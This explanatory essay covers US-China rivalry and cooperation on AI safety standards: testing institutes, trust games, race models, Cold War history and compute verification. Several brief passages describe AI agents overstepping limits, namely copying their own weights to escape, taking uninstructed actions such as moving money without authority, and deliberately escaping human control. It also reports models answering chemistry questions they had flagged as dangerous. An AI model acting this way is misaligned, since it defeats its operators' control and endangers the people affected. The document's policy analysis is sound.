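# Great-power rivalry and international cooperation on AI safety standards

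## The rivalry, the standards and the question

An AI safety standard is a stated requirement or agreed practice for testing, securing, releasing or monitoring AI models to prevent serious harm. Some are legally binding and others are voluntary. Standards matter most for frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, and the United States and China build the most advanced of these. Both countries are great powers, meaning that no other state can reliably force a rule on either. They are also military rivals. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Sheehan (2026) writes that each views AI as critical to a contest for supremacy. Their leaders met at summits in 2026 and agreed to open government talks on AI, but no authority above them can write rules for both.

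### What a safety standard looks like

The best-known standards call for testing a model before release. In the United States, a small centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, does this testing. NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes agreements under which the centre examines models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their public release. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what a model can do, including things it would normally refuse to do. By the time of the announcement, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

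DualChem, which the company Scale AI built with the centre, consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. It measures "uplift", the help a model gives a user beyond what that person already knows. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The models were right about half the time, and the best about 67% of the time. More worryingly, models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases. Scale doesn't release the data, because a model that has been trained on the questions can get a high score that means little.

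Methods for evaluating AI are still new. Early in 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), its guidance on measuring uplift, was published on 24 November and is open for comment until 22 February 2027, so a country that adopted American practice on uplift today would be working from a draft.

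Other standards protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Three US agencies addressed this in October 2026 in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices. The agencies were NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA), which does electronic spying, and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. They advise developers to find and restrict the channels through which an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself using software tools, could copy weights. This advice is aimed at models that escape by their own actions, though a spy could use many of the same channels.

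The ten practices also cover incident reporting. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. This includes an agent moving money without authority, but not an agent tricked by an attacker, because the attacker instructed it. After an incident, the developer should coordinate with those affected, notify the government and share information publicly. Slides from a NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish between reporting and information sharing, which people often confuse. A report is a formal notification to a designated authority, while information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments.

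### Who writes the standards

Companies write many of the rules they follow. The leading developers publish safety frameworks describing the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they would do if they found one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that some frameworks lack commitments and that companies have sometimes fallen short of promises to invest in safety.

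On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of the largest US AI companies signed voluntary standards, described as "morally binding" in the headline of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the accord covers independent audits and protection against AI systems getting into places they should not, and that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee safety. More than a month later, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

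The centre at NIST began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The latest name fits Trump's instruction that federal agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI. The centre's position is weak. According to the Associated Press report carried by ABC News, it has no permanent leader and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and its officials have lately had to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI still issues guidance, but it has stopped publishing its findings on how safely particular models perform. Those findings were probably its most useful output for foreign governments trying to learn the results of American testing.

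A separate US process runs largely in secret. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before first releasing them to selected partners. The NSA's director sets the classified threshold for hacking ability and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement for having no outside check. The order does not require developers to get a licence, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

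Britain has the AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, and Japan has the Japan AI Safety Institute. Such national bodies meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, which started in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has since published a list of key practices and open questions on measurement. China was not a founding member. The European Union has binding rules under the EU AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the Act, and the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC draft technical standards to accompany it.

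China's rules are binding too. Developers must register and test their models, and experts from industry, universities and government write the technical standards. Sheehan calls this the most extensive and detailed AI regulation in the world. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, leads on the rules, and a national committee on cybersecurity standards known as TC260 drafts many of the technical documents. The early rules were designed to censor what AI could say online. Later rules covered labels for AI-generated content, limits on companion chatbots and the first safeguards for agents. Research on the dangers of frontier models is a newer field in China than in the United States, which tests models for weapons and hacking risks but lets companies choose whether to take part. Officials from the two countries may therefore have different harms in mind when they talk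 about "AI safety".

### Why one country's standards matter to another

Baker and colleagues worry about misuse of AI in biological and cyber attacks, accidents with unreliable systems in high-stakes uses, and the loss of human control over highly capable systems. These harms do not stay in the developer's country. The first reason *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives for rivals cooperating on technology is that no single state can manage some risks effectively.

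In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, which anyone in the world can download and run. Z.ai's testing, or lack of it, therefore matters to Americans, and the NIST centre made its own assessment of the model. Around the end of July, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, according to Rozen's (2026) Reuters report, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. Such tools can also breach networks abroad.

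For some risks, then, caution by one side alone achieves little. Baker and colleagues argue that if a careless developer anywhere can give terrorists access to a weapon recipe, the country that holds back may put itself at a disadvantage and hardly reduce the danger. But a hospital that relies on an American model is safer if the developer tested it properly, whatever China does. Sheehan thinks each country can act to reduce the risks regardless of what the other does, because each believes its own national security depends on it. The debate depends partly on how much one country's caution can achieve alone.

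### Why military rivalry works against them

Testing takes time, and governments that fear falling behind see the delay as a loss. Baker and colleagues found that lawmakers in both the United States and China were backing away from their more ambitious proposals. Lobbyists in Washington argued that strict rules would hand America's lead to China, while the argument in China was that failing to develop was itself the greatest threat to security. In May 2026 Trump called off the signing of an earlier version of the June order because he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead", as quoted in the newsletter binarybreakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026).

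Commercial competition is a cause as well as military rivalry. Much of what Baker and colleagues describe, such as rushed product launches, comes from companies racing each other for customers, and would presumably continue if relations between the two governments improved. Rivalry also doesn't reduce all testing, since a spy agency has good reason to find out how well a model can hack. The NSA wants access to "all" models, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The fear that regulation will make a country lose the race may also be exaggerated, since in Sheehan's view China's regulations did not dramatically slow its developers.

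The rivalry's stronger effect may be on disclosure. A test result that shows what a model can do to a computer network is useful to both its defenders and would-be attackers, so governments classify it and the other side doesn't see it. Sheehan writes that without information, leaders in each country will assume that the other is giving up safety to win the race.

Proposals for common rules then meet suspicion. CAISSI's mission, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes looking for backdoors in adversaries' systems and helping to ensure "U.S. dominance of international SI standards". A Chinese official who reads that could reasonably see an American offer of shared tests as a bid for advantage. American officials worry that China will offer progress on safety only in return for looser US export controls on advanced AI chips.

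Scholars of international relations call the underlying problem the security dilemma. When one state takes steps to protect itself, another feels threatened, so both arm and neither is safer. Similarly, when a family buys a heavy car for protection in a crash, the road becomes more dangerous for people in small cars, so the neighbours buy heavy cars too, even though nobody meant any harm. A state that speeds up its military AI as a precaution can set off the same sequence.

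Trust is one state's estimate of how likely the other is to reciprocate cooperation rather than exploit it. People make a similar estimate when they lend a neighbour a ladder, and revise it depending on whether the neighbour returns the ladder.

Verification means checking that the other side keeps an agreement without relying on its word. For AI, this might mean proof that a model passed agreed tests before its wide release. Baker and colleagues think states could verify agreements with monitoring built into or attached to AI chips, along with whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work, but many of the technologies do not exist yet, or no one has seriously tried to cheat them.

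Relative gains are what one side gets from a deal compared with what its rival gets. Suppose two bakeries on one street could buy flour together, saving one of them £1,000 a year and the other £5,000. The bakery that saves less may still refuse, because its competitor could spend the difference on undercutting it. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the state that leads in AI may likewise turn down joint safety research that would help its rival catch up.

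### Signing, sharing and changing practice

People who say that cooperation on AI has succeeded or failed often mix up three different outcomes. The first is that states sign a text. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the EU affirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards good uses, with no joint effort to act on it. The second is that states share knowledge or work together, as the American and British institutes did when they ran a joint testing exercise. The third, and the only one that makes a model less dangerous, is that developers change what they do. They might hold back a release after a bad test, secure a model's weights, or report an incident they would have preferred not to disclose.

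Signing an agreement, learning about a risk and changing practice can each happen without the others. Companies have signed the September accord, but outsiders cannot yet tell whether it changed any release. Scale's work on DualChem showed that some models answer questions they have themselves flagged as risky, but those models will keep doing so until somebody retrains them. China made testing compulsory although no treaty required it. It is tempting to count signatures because they are public the same day, while a developer's internal practice is hard to see from outside.

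### The question and four answers

How could developers in rival countries come to test, secure and report to a good standard? One answer is to ease the military rivalry and build trust first, on the view that only then will states share what they know and adopt each other's best practice. Another, close to Sheehan's, is to cooperate narrowly on dangers both sides recognise, without waiting for trust or an end to the rivalry. A third is to impose the standard by punishing refusal with lost market access, withheld chips or sanctions. The last is to secure a technological lead, so that the country in front can be careful without falling behind and can set terms for the rest.

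A government could combine some of these answers, for example by trying to hold a lead in chips while it talks about incidents. But the answers rest on conflicting beliefs about whether trust must come before cooperation, whether safety knowledge can be shared across borders without strengthening a rival, and whether a state will keep to a standard it did not choose.

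## The case for easing military rivalry first

Supporters of easing military rivalry first think that how careful a government is with AI depends largely on how much it fears attack. If Washington and Beijing feared each other less, misjudging the other's intentions would do less harm. Each could then risk small acts of cooperation, and trust would grow as the other side reciprocated. Officials would then let their experts meet and share what they know about testing models and securing weights. The experts have to meet because some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can't fully write it down and have to learn it by working together. Each country would then adopt practices that its own engineers understood, and would keep to them because it regarded them as its own.

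This approach begins with détente, a deliberate easing of military and political tension between states that remain rivals. Governments could start with confidence-building measures, which are limited steps to prevent misunderstanding and show restraint, such as a hotline or advance notice of military exercises. Later they could cut forces or pull them back from places like the Taiwan Strait.

Much of the reasoning comes from a 1978 article by the American political scientist Robert Jervis on cooperation under the security dilemma. He argued that fear of exploitation is the main driver of the dilemma. A state can take a chance on a rival if it could survive a betrayal, but has to assume the worst if one betrayal would ruin it. Jervis also thought the dilemma was most severe when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. AI seems to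 meet the second condition, since a model's hacking skills are useful to both attackers and defenders.

### A trust game with numbers

Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to hold back powerful models until they pass agreed safety tests. Holding back counts as cooperating. The table shows how many points one of them gets.

| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 |
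| It refuses and the rival cooperates (it exploits the rival) | 3 |
| Both refuse | 2 |
| It cooperates and the rival refuses (the rival exploits it) | 0 |

A trustworthy rival has the same payoffs, so it would rather cooperate than exploit. An untrustworthy rival never cooperates. Let *p* be the chance that the rival is trustworthy, and assume that a trustworthy rival will cooperate. Cooperating then yields an average of 4*p*, since it yields 4 if the rival is trustworthy and nothing otherwise. Refusing yields an average of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Cooperating is at least as good as refusing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be at least 2/3.

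Suppose that lower military tension raises the exploited state's payoff from 0 to 1. An American president who delays a model by six months and then learns that China did not delay its own is worse off in any case, but much more so if the two navies are confronting each other. Cooperating now yields 1 + 3*p* on average and refusing still yields 2 + *p*, so the threshold falls to 1/2. A government that puts the odds of the rival cooperating at 60% would have refused earlier and can now cooperate, even though the rival is no more honest.

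Easing tension does not always lower the threshold, which depends on the gap between a state's payoff from mutual refusal and its payoff from being exploited. If détente also raises the payoff from mutual refusal from 2 to 3, the gap is 2 points again and the threshold returns to 2/3. So easing has to protect the state that gets cheated, and a general improvement in relations may not do that.

Fear of AI can also lower the threshold. If both governments came to believe that unrestrained development was dangerous, mutual refusal might be worth 1 instead of 2. With the other payoffs as in the table, the threshold would again be 1/2, without any détente. Greminger (2026) similarly writes in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* that a shared perception of threat may be enough to get rivals to negotiate. The game therefore shows that détente can help, but not that it has to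 come first.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, analysed the general version of this game and found that cooperation requires each side's trust in the other to reach the threshold. Suppose everyone knew that China was trustworthy, but Chinese leaders doubted the Americans. China would refuse to cooperate, and the United States would refuse because it expected China's refusal. Even when both sides trust each other enough, they can fail to cooperate, since a state that expects a refusal does best to refuse.

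### Making the first move

In 1962, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to ease military rivalry. One government announces a series of small concessions and invites its rival to reciprocate. It carries out the concessions on schedule even if the rival does nothing at first. It keeps its nuclear deterrent throughout and answers any attempt to take advantage. If the rival reciprocates, the government makes larger concessions.

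The game gives some support to moving first. Suppose the rival sees the first move and, if trustworthy, copies it. If the first mover refuses to cooperate, the rival refuses too, and the first mover gets 2 points. Cooperating earns 4*p* points on average, where *p* is the chance that the rival is trustworthy, so it is worthwhile if that chance is at least 1/2, even at the original level of tension. But if a trustworthy rival mistakes one friendly move in four for a hostile one, cooperating earns only 3*p*, and the required chance rises back to 2/3. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also found, more generally, that taking turns favours peace as long as misreadings are rare.

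Another weakness of small concessions is that a state planning to cheat can make them too. The political scientist Andrew Kydd addressed this problem in a 2000 article and a 2005 book. He looked for costly signals, which are concessions that a trustworthy state would be willing to make but an untrustworthy one would not.

A two-round version of the game, with a smaller deal before the main one, shows how this works. A trustworthy state gets 4 points from mutual cooperation and 3 from exploiting its rival. An untrustworthy state gets the reverse, and it may now cooperate in the first round to trick its rival. Each side thinks there is only a 1/3 chance that the other is trustworthy. If the first deal has half the stakes of the second, a trustworthy state can expect about 3.3 points over both rounds from cooperating at once and 3.2 from refusing. An untrustworthy state can expect about 3.2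 from cooperating and 3.3 from refusing, so it refuses and reveals that it is untrustworthy. If the first deal has only a fifth of the stakes, an untrustworthy state does better by cooperating first as a trick. If the two deals are equally large, even a trustworthy state won't risk cooperating in the first round.

Trustworthy and untrustworthy states lose the same amount when a rival cheats them, but only an untrustworthy state gives up something it wants by not cheating. Kydd concluded that there is always a medium-sized concession that lets trustworthy states recognise each other, however little they trust each other at the start.

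### Gorbachev's concessions

Kydd's main example was Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985. That August he stopped Soviet nuclear tests, but the United States kept testing, and American officials dismissed the move as propaganda. Gorbachev then made larger concessions. In December 1987 he and President Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The Soviet Union destroyed about 1,850 missiles and the United States about 850. In February 1988 Gorbachev announced that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan. That December he told the United Nations that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 people and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, where they could have led an attack on the West.

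Kydd counts these steps as costly signals because a Soviet leadership planning such an attack would have been giving up the means to carry it out. Several historians also argue that trust played a large part in what happened. Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, describes the end of the Cold War as a story of developing trust. Greiner, in *The INF Treaty in Perspective*, argues that the missiles would have stayed in Europe if the two leaders had not come to trust each other. According to *Accepting Vulnerability in the making of the INF Treaty*, Gorbachev's view of the United States changed partly because of his inner circle and partly because he came to understand how mutual fear fed the security dilemma. On this account, even agreeing to inspections was an act of trust, because it left his country exposed.

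*The End of the Cold War* disputes this. It finds that Washington and Moscow remained acutely uncertain about each other's intentions through the INF Treaty, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the troop cuts, and kept competing. Events in Washington fit that reading fairly well. George H. W. Bush took office in January 1989, after all these concessions, and ordered a months-long review of policy towards Moscow. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, suspected that Gorbachev's friendliness was meant to divide the Western alliance.

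If the sceptics are right about the dates, the two governments signed a major arms treaty before they trusted each other. That would count against the view that trust must come before agreement. It would count less against the claim that military concessions build trust, because trust could have been growing while much suspicion remained.

The case is harder to apply to the United States and China. Gorbachev led a country in economic trouble and had his own reasons to spend less on weapons, and he gave up much more than he got. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to make cuts on that scale unilaterally. Pausing an AI training run is also easier to reverse than destroying a missile, because the developer can restart the run the next day. Some of what Gorbachev did may be easier to copy. He released dissidents from internal exile and made it easier for Soviet Jews to emigrate, which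 raised Western trust without giving Washington anything to exploit. A strict domestic law on AI safety might work similarly, since it would protect the country that passed it whatever its rival did.

### How well people read signals

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) tested Kydd's two-round game on 321 people, almost all undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. The computer assigned each player to be either trustworthy or untrustworthy and told them the chance that their partner was trustworthy (1/3, 1/2 or 2/3). Players then chose whether to cooperate in the first round, where the stakes ranged from a fifth to twice those of the second.

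Kydd's mechanism worked, but not nearly as well as the theory predicts. Pairs of trustworthy players did best when the first-round stakes were neither very low nor very high. But even with the best odds and stakes, only 54% of these pairs cooperated in the second round, while the theory predicted that all would. When the odds were 1/3, between 60% and 80% of trustworthy pairs ended in conflict even at middling stakes. Many players were more suspicious than was good for them. In one version with high odds, a trustworthy player could expect to earn 91 cents by cooperating first and 65 cents by refusing, but a good number refused.

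Untrustworthy players often made friendly first moves too. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of these moves when the stakes were lowest and nearly 85% when they were highest, so even at the highest stakes about one in six came from a player who was better off cheating.

Yoder and Haynes point out that foreign-policy officials may reason better than students do. But if officials behave at all like the student players, a concession made in deep mistrust will often fail, and supporters of détente should expect to repeat it. Reassurance worked better when players started with more trust, which also gives those supporters an argument for easing military rivalry first.

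### Enmity in a race to build AI

The trust game leaves out the race itself. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster, so a safety level of 0.75 means a 25% chance of disaster.

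A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 minus *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. A team that cuts its safety a little becomes slightly more likely to win, which matters more to it the more it dislikes its rivals, but also slightly more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. Teams keep cutting until the two effects balance. The resulting safety level is the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, capped at 1. With two teams and a maximum capability of 1.5, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises the safety level from 0.75 to 1, which is complete safety.

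Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know more. With the same two teams, the chance of disaster comes out as follows.

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 50% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 52% | 30% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every row of the table. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering it by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries or merging projects. These suggestions are close to the trust-first programme.

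Knowledge of capabilities can increase the danger because teams can see when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows it is weak skimps on safety to compensate. When both teams' capabilities are public, a leader with a rival close behind can't be careful without risking its lead, and the rival knows that a small risk might win the race. Teams without this information can't tell when cutting corners would help.

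In the table, revealing the rival's capability makes things slightly worse when enmity is high and slightly better when it is low, so it would make sense to ease tensions before the experts meet. But the differences are small and depend on the numbers chosen. With a maximum capability of 2, revealing the rival's capability makes things worse at both levels of enmity. The model also covers only knowledge of who is ahead, not knowledge of how to make AI safe. Experts comparing test results may find it hard to share safety knowledge without also revealing something about who is ahead.

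*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a team with a lower score can still win. A race is "decisive" if a small lead makes victory very likely. When the race is not very decisive, cutting corners on safety gains little, and openness is safer than secrecy because a team that sees it is far behind stops taking risks. In a highly decisive race, openness is more dangerous than secrecy. In the paper's simulation with enmity at 0.9, this switch came at the level of decisiveness where a lead of 0.1 in score gives roughly a 65% chance of winning.

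Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and found that the Soviet Union had 4. Honest Soviet disclosure might have prevented that race. The launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 had the opposite effect. It showed Americans that the Soviets were slightly ahead, which set off the space race.

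Greater enmity never raised safety in this model and usually lowered it, regardless of what the teams knew. But Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that a very decisive race can become as dangerous as possible even when enmity is low. They note that enmity may arise because states are already rivals, or because the technology is so powerful that losing even to a milder competitor would be a disaster. Détente can reduce the first source of enmity but does little about the second. Greminger quotes Trump as saying of AI in July 2026, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period." A president who believes that has a reason to hurry even if relations with Beijing improve.

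Easing military rivalry may help even if the rivals remain adversaries. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy technologies before learning how to make them safe. In the model, a state that is behind holds back a risky technology until it catches up with the leader, provided the two are only moderately adversarial.

### Objections and replies

All of this assumes that leaders would rather cooperate with a careful rival than beat it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out how supporters of racing see the payoffs. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. With these payoffs, which form a prisoner's dilemma, a government does better by racing even if it is certain the other will not, so more trust would not change its choice.

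Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject these payoffs. They argue that racing raises risks that the winner would also face, such as losing control of AI or provoking a preventive war, and that winning might not bring domination. If they are right, the trust game is the better description. But leaders act on the payoffs they believe in, and persuading a government that winning the race would leave it worse off may depend more on evidence about AI than on better military relations.

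Even leaders who want to cooperate can misread each other. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan as Speaker of the US House of Representatives, which most Americans thought was consistent with existing policy but China saw as a significant escalation. In their repeated game between two trustworthy states, the outcome depended on whether a state could tell that its rival had misread it. If it could, it tried again, and the two eventually settled into peace. If it couldn't, it might mistake the rival's angry response for aggression, and the conflict could become permanent.

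Distrust makes this worse because, as *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* argues, leaders who already expect bad faith tend to dismiss friendly signals. Its remedy, which is close to Osgood's, is a series of small agreements that let each side test whether the other keeps its word without risking much. Hotlines and regular talks similarly help a government find out when the other side has misunderstood it, so that it can correct the mistake with its next concession.

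The models also represent each state as a single player with one set of beliefs. But governments contain people who disagree about the rival, and the same Soviet concessions impressed Reagan more than they impressed Scowcroft. Supporters of détente can reply that lower tension helps the cautious side. An official who warns that China will take advantage of a delay is less persuasive when the delay would do less harm.

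That reply doesn't cover the commercial race between developers, which would continue after military rivalry eased. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, increasing the number of racing teams from two to four lowers the safety level from 1 to 0.75 when maximum capability is 1.5, enmity is 0.5 and no team knows its own or any other team's capability.

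## The case for narrow cooperation while the rivalry continues

Easing a military rivalry can take years, while AI developers release new models every few months. Supporters of narrow cooperation would therefore start while the rivalry continues. They think hostile governments can work together when they fear the same disaster and can check what each other is doing. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that scientists should build the means of checking while trust is still scarce, rather than wait for trust to be rebuilt before cooperating.

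Some cooperation needs almost no verification. If each country would test its models for weapons risks regardless of what its rival did, the two can share what they learn. Verification matters when a country would hold back only if its rival did too.

### Three agendas for talks

Under Sheehan's plan for "AI safety in parallel", each country takes precautions for its own security and shares some of what it learns. Officials would meet to exchange warnings about new threats and methods of testing for dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen or deliberately escaping human control. Experts who don't represent their governments would discuss less sensitive subjects in Track II dialogues. Americans could also learn how Chinese regulators run compulsory registration and testing, without copying China's limits on speech.

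Sheehan would exclude bargaining over chips from the talks, because a government that takes up safety only to win looser export controls will do the work half-heartedly. If looser controls are all China wants, Sheehan thinks the Americans should walk away. A binding agreement would be welcome but isn't necessary.

Sheehan considers trust "both unrealistic and unnecessary" for this purpose. American officials can't know whether a Chinese official who promises to test for some danger will do it, but a long technical conversation often shows whether the Chinese side has thought seriously about the problem.

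In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) adopt the idea of parallel action and suggest a short list of subjects: hacking; help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons; and AI errors that could cause catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure. Specialists from government agencies would meet regularly to share how they test models for these dangers before release and how they reduce the risks. They might agree to contact each other between meetings if something urgent happened.

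MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls and any trading of concessions off the agenda. The United States would not press China to restrict its open-weight models, because Chinese officials would see that as a disguised attempt to hold back their industry, and because Washington encourages such models at home. The agenda would also exclude Chinese access to the most capable American models, since no American politician could easily defend it. Their example of a good outcome is the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government had its own reasons for the policy, and the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

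*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), from the research institute RAND, proposes a different limit on cooperation. It suggests that avoiding technical methods altogether may be safer, because many of them also help developers build more capable systems. A developer could use a test of hacking ability, for example, to train a model to hack. Officials would instead discuss how they manage risk, how developers report incidents and which abilities should count as red lines. RAND thought the United States could learn from China about incident reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it, while Americans were still discussing how to design it.

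Supporters of narrow talks disagree about what the talks should cover. Testing methods are central to the Carnegie and Brookings proposals, but RAND would rather leave them out. RAND would discuss red lines immediately, while MacCarthy and Schonander would wait. Warnings about incidents are probably the easiest subject, because a warning helps the country that receives it and need not reveal much about how the sender's models work. In September 2026, China and the US agreed to set up a channel for such warnings, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

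### How checking can replace trust

In the trust game, a state that cooperates while its rival cheats gets 0 points, and it should cooperate only if it puts the chance of a trustworthy rival at 2/3 or more. Suppose the two countries agree to hold back powerful models for a year, and the United States would discover Chinese cheating after three months and stop holding back too. If China cheats, the United States gets 0 points for the first three months and 2 points, the payoff when both refuse, for the other nine, which averages 1.5 over the year.

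If *p* is the chance that the rival is trustworthy, cooperating now yields 4*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*) = 1.5 + 2.5*p*. Refusing still yields 2 + *p*. Cooperating is at least as good when 1.5*p* ≥ 0.5, so the threshold falls to 1/3. An American president who thought China would probably cheat could therefore still sign, provided they put the chance that China was trustworthy at 1/3 or higher.

Early detection also reduces what a state can gain by cheating. An untrustworthy state gets 4 points from exploiting its rival and 3 from mutual cooperation. If its rival finds out after three months, it gets 4 for a quarter of the year and 2 for the rest, which averages 2.5. It would do better to keep the agreement if it expects its rival to do the same. With these numbers, cheating earns more points than mutual cooperation only if it stays hidden for more than six months.

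In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) recommends a pact built on this principle. She once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering. She writes that perfect verification is impossible, but that cheating can be detectable and have serious enough consequences that complying is the rational choice.

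The same arithmetic explains why Sheehan can do without verification. Some precautions are worth taking even if the rival refuses. For these precautions, the payoff from cooperating alone is at least 2, so the threshold is zero.

The case for cooperation depends heavily on what a country can do by cheating before its rival notices. If a three-month head start let it build something the rival could never match, detection would help the rival little, and the payoff from being exploited would stay near 0. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in frontier AI and finds that this danger grows over time, because increasing computing power lets a country that secretly resumes work reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving its rival less time to respond. In one example, the two countries can sustain the pause for just under 19 months. The monitoring also has to cost no more than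 either country gains from cooperating.

Detecting violations is useful only if states respond to them, and research on verification offers less guidance on how to respond. Baker and colleagues leave enforcement aside. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of verification methods, does not specify what a state should do after it detects cheating.

### What each side could check

Baker and colleagues divide verification into confirming that declared computing sites are doing what their owner says and confirming that there are no large undeclared ones. A cheater will pick the easier route, so if inspectors would catch misuse of a declared site 90% of the time but find a hidden site only 40% of the time, the chance of detection is 40%. Using several methods on each route makes detection more likely. Three independent methods that each miss half of all violations would together miss only one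 in eight.

Sites that train frontier models use thousands of specialised chips for months, so they are hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* relies on one study suggesting that outsiders can detect a site with the computing power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That study doesn't establish how small a site must be to escape notice.

Once a site has been found, a power meter gives a clue to what its chips are doing, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Training a model draws electricity in large, coordinated peaks, while running a finished model tends to use less power at a steadier rate. The meter exposes almost nothing about the model itself, but an operator might be able to disguise one kind of work as the other.

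A stronger method is to log what the chips do and re-run a random sample of the work, much as a tax office audits some returns. Inspectors then check whether the unexplained computing time is enough to hide a violation. Suppose a site's 10,000 chips provide 240,000 chip-hours a day, and the checks account for 95% of those hours. A banned training run needing 20 million chip-hours would take about four and a half years on the remaining 12,000 a day, but ten such sites working together could finish it in under six months. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect developers to get better at spreading training across sites. They would therefore concentrate on tracking chips through the supply chain and rely less on finding secret buildings.

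Re-running the work could expose code and data, so it would have to happen in a computing centre that both sides consider secure. Scher and Thiergart say this would be difficult. The engineering firm Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) that it is building a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Amodo has an interest in this technology succeeding, and its pilot is far smaller than a site with tens of thousands of chips. The startup Lucid Computing has a government-funded team that tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the failures as well as the successes.

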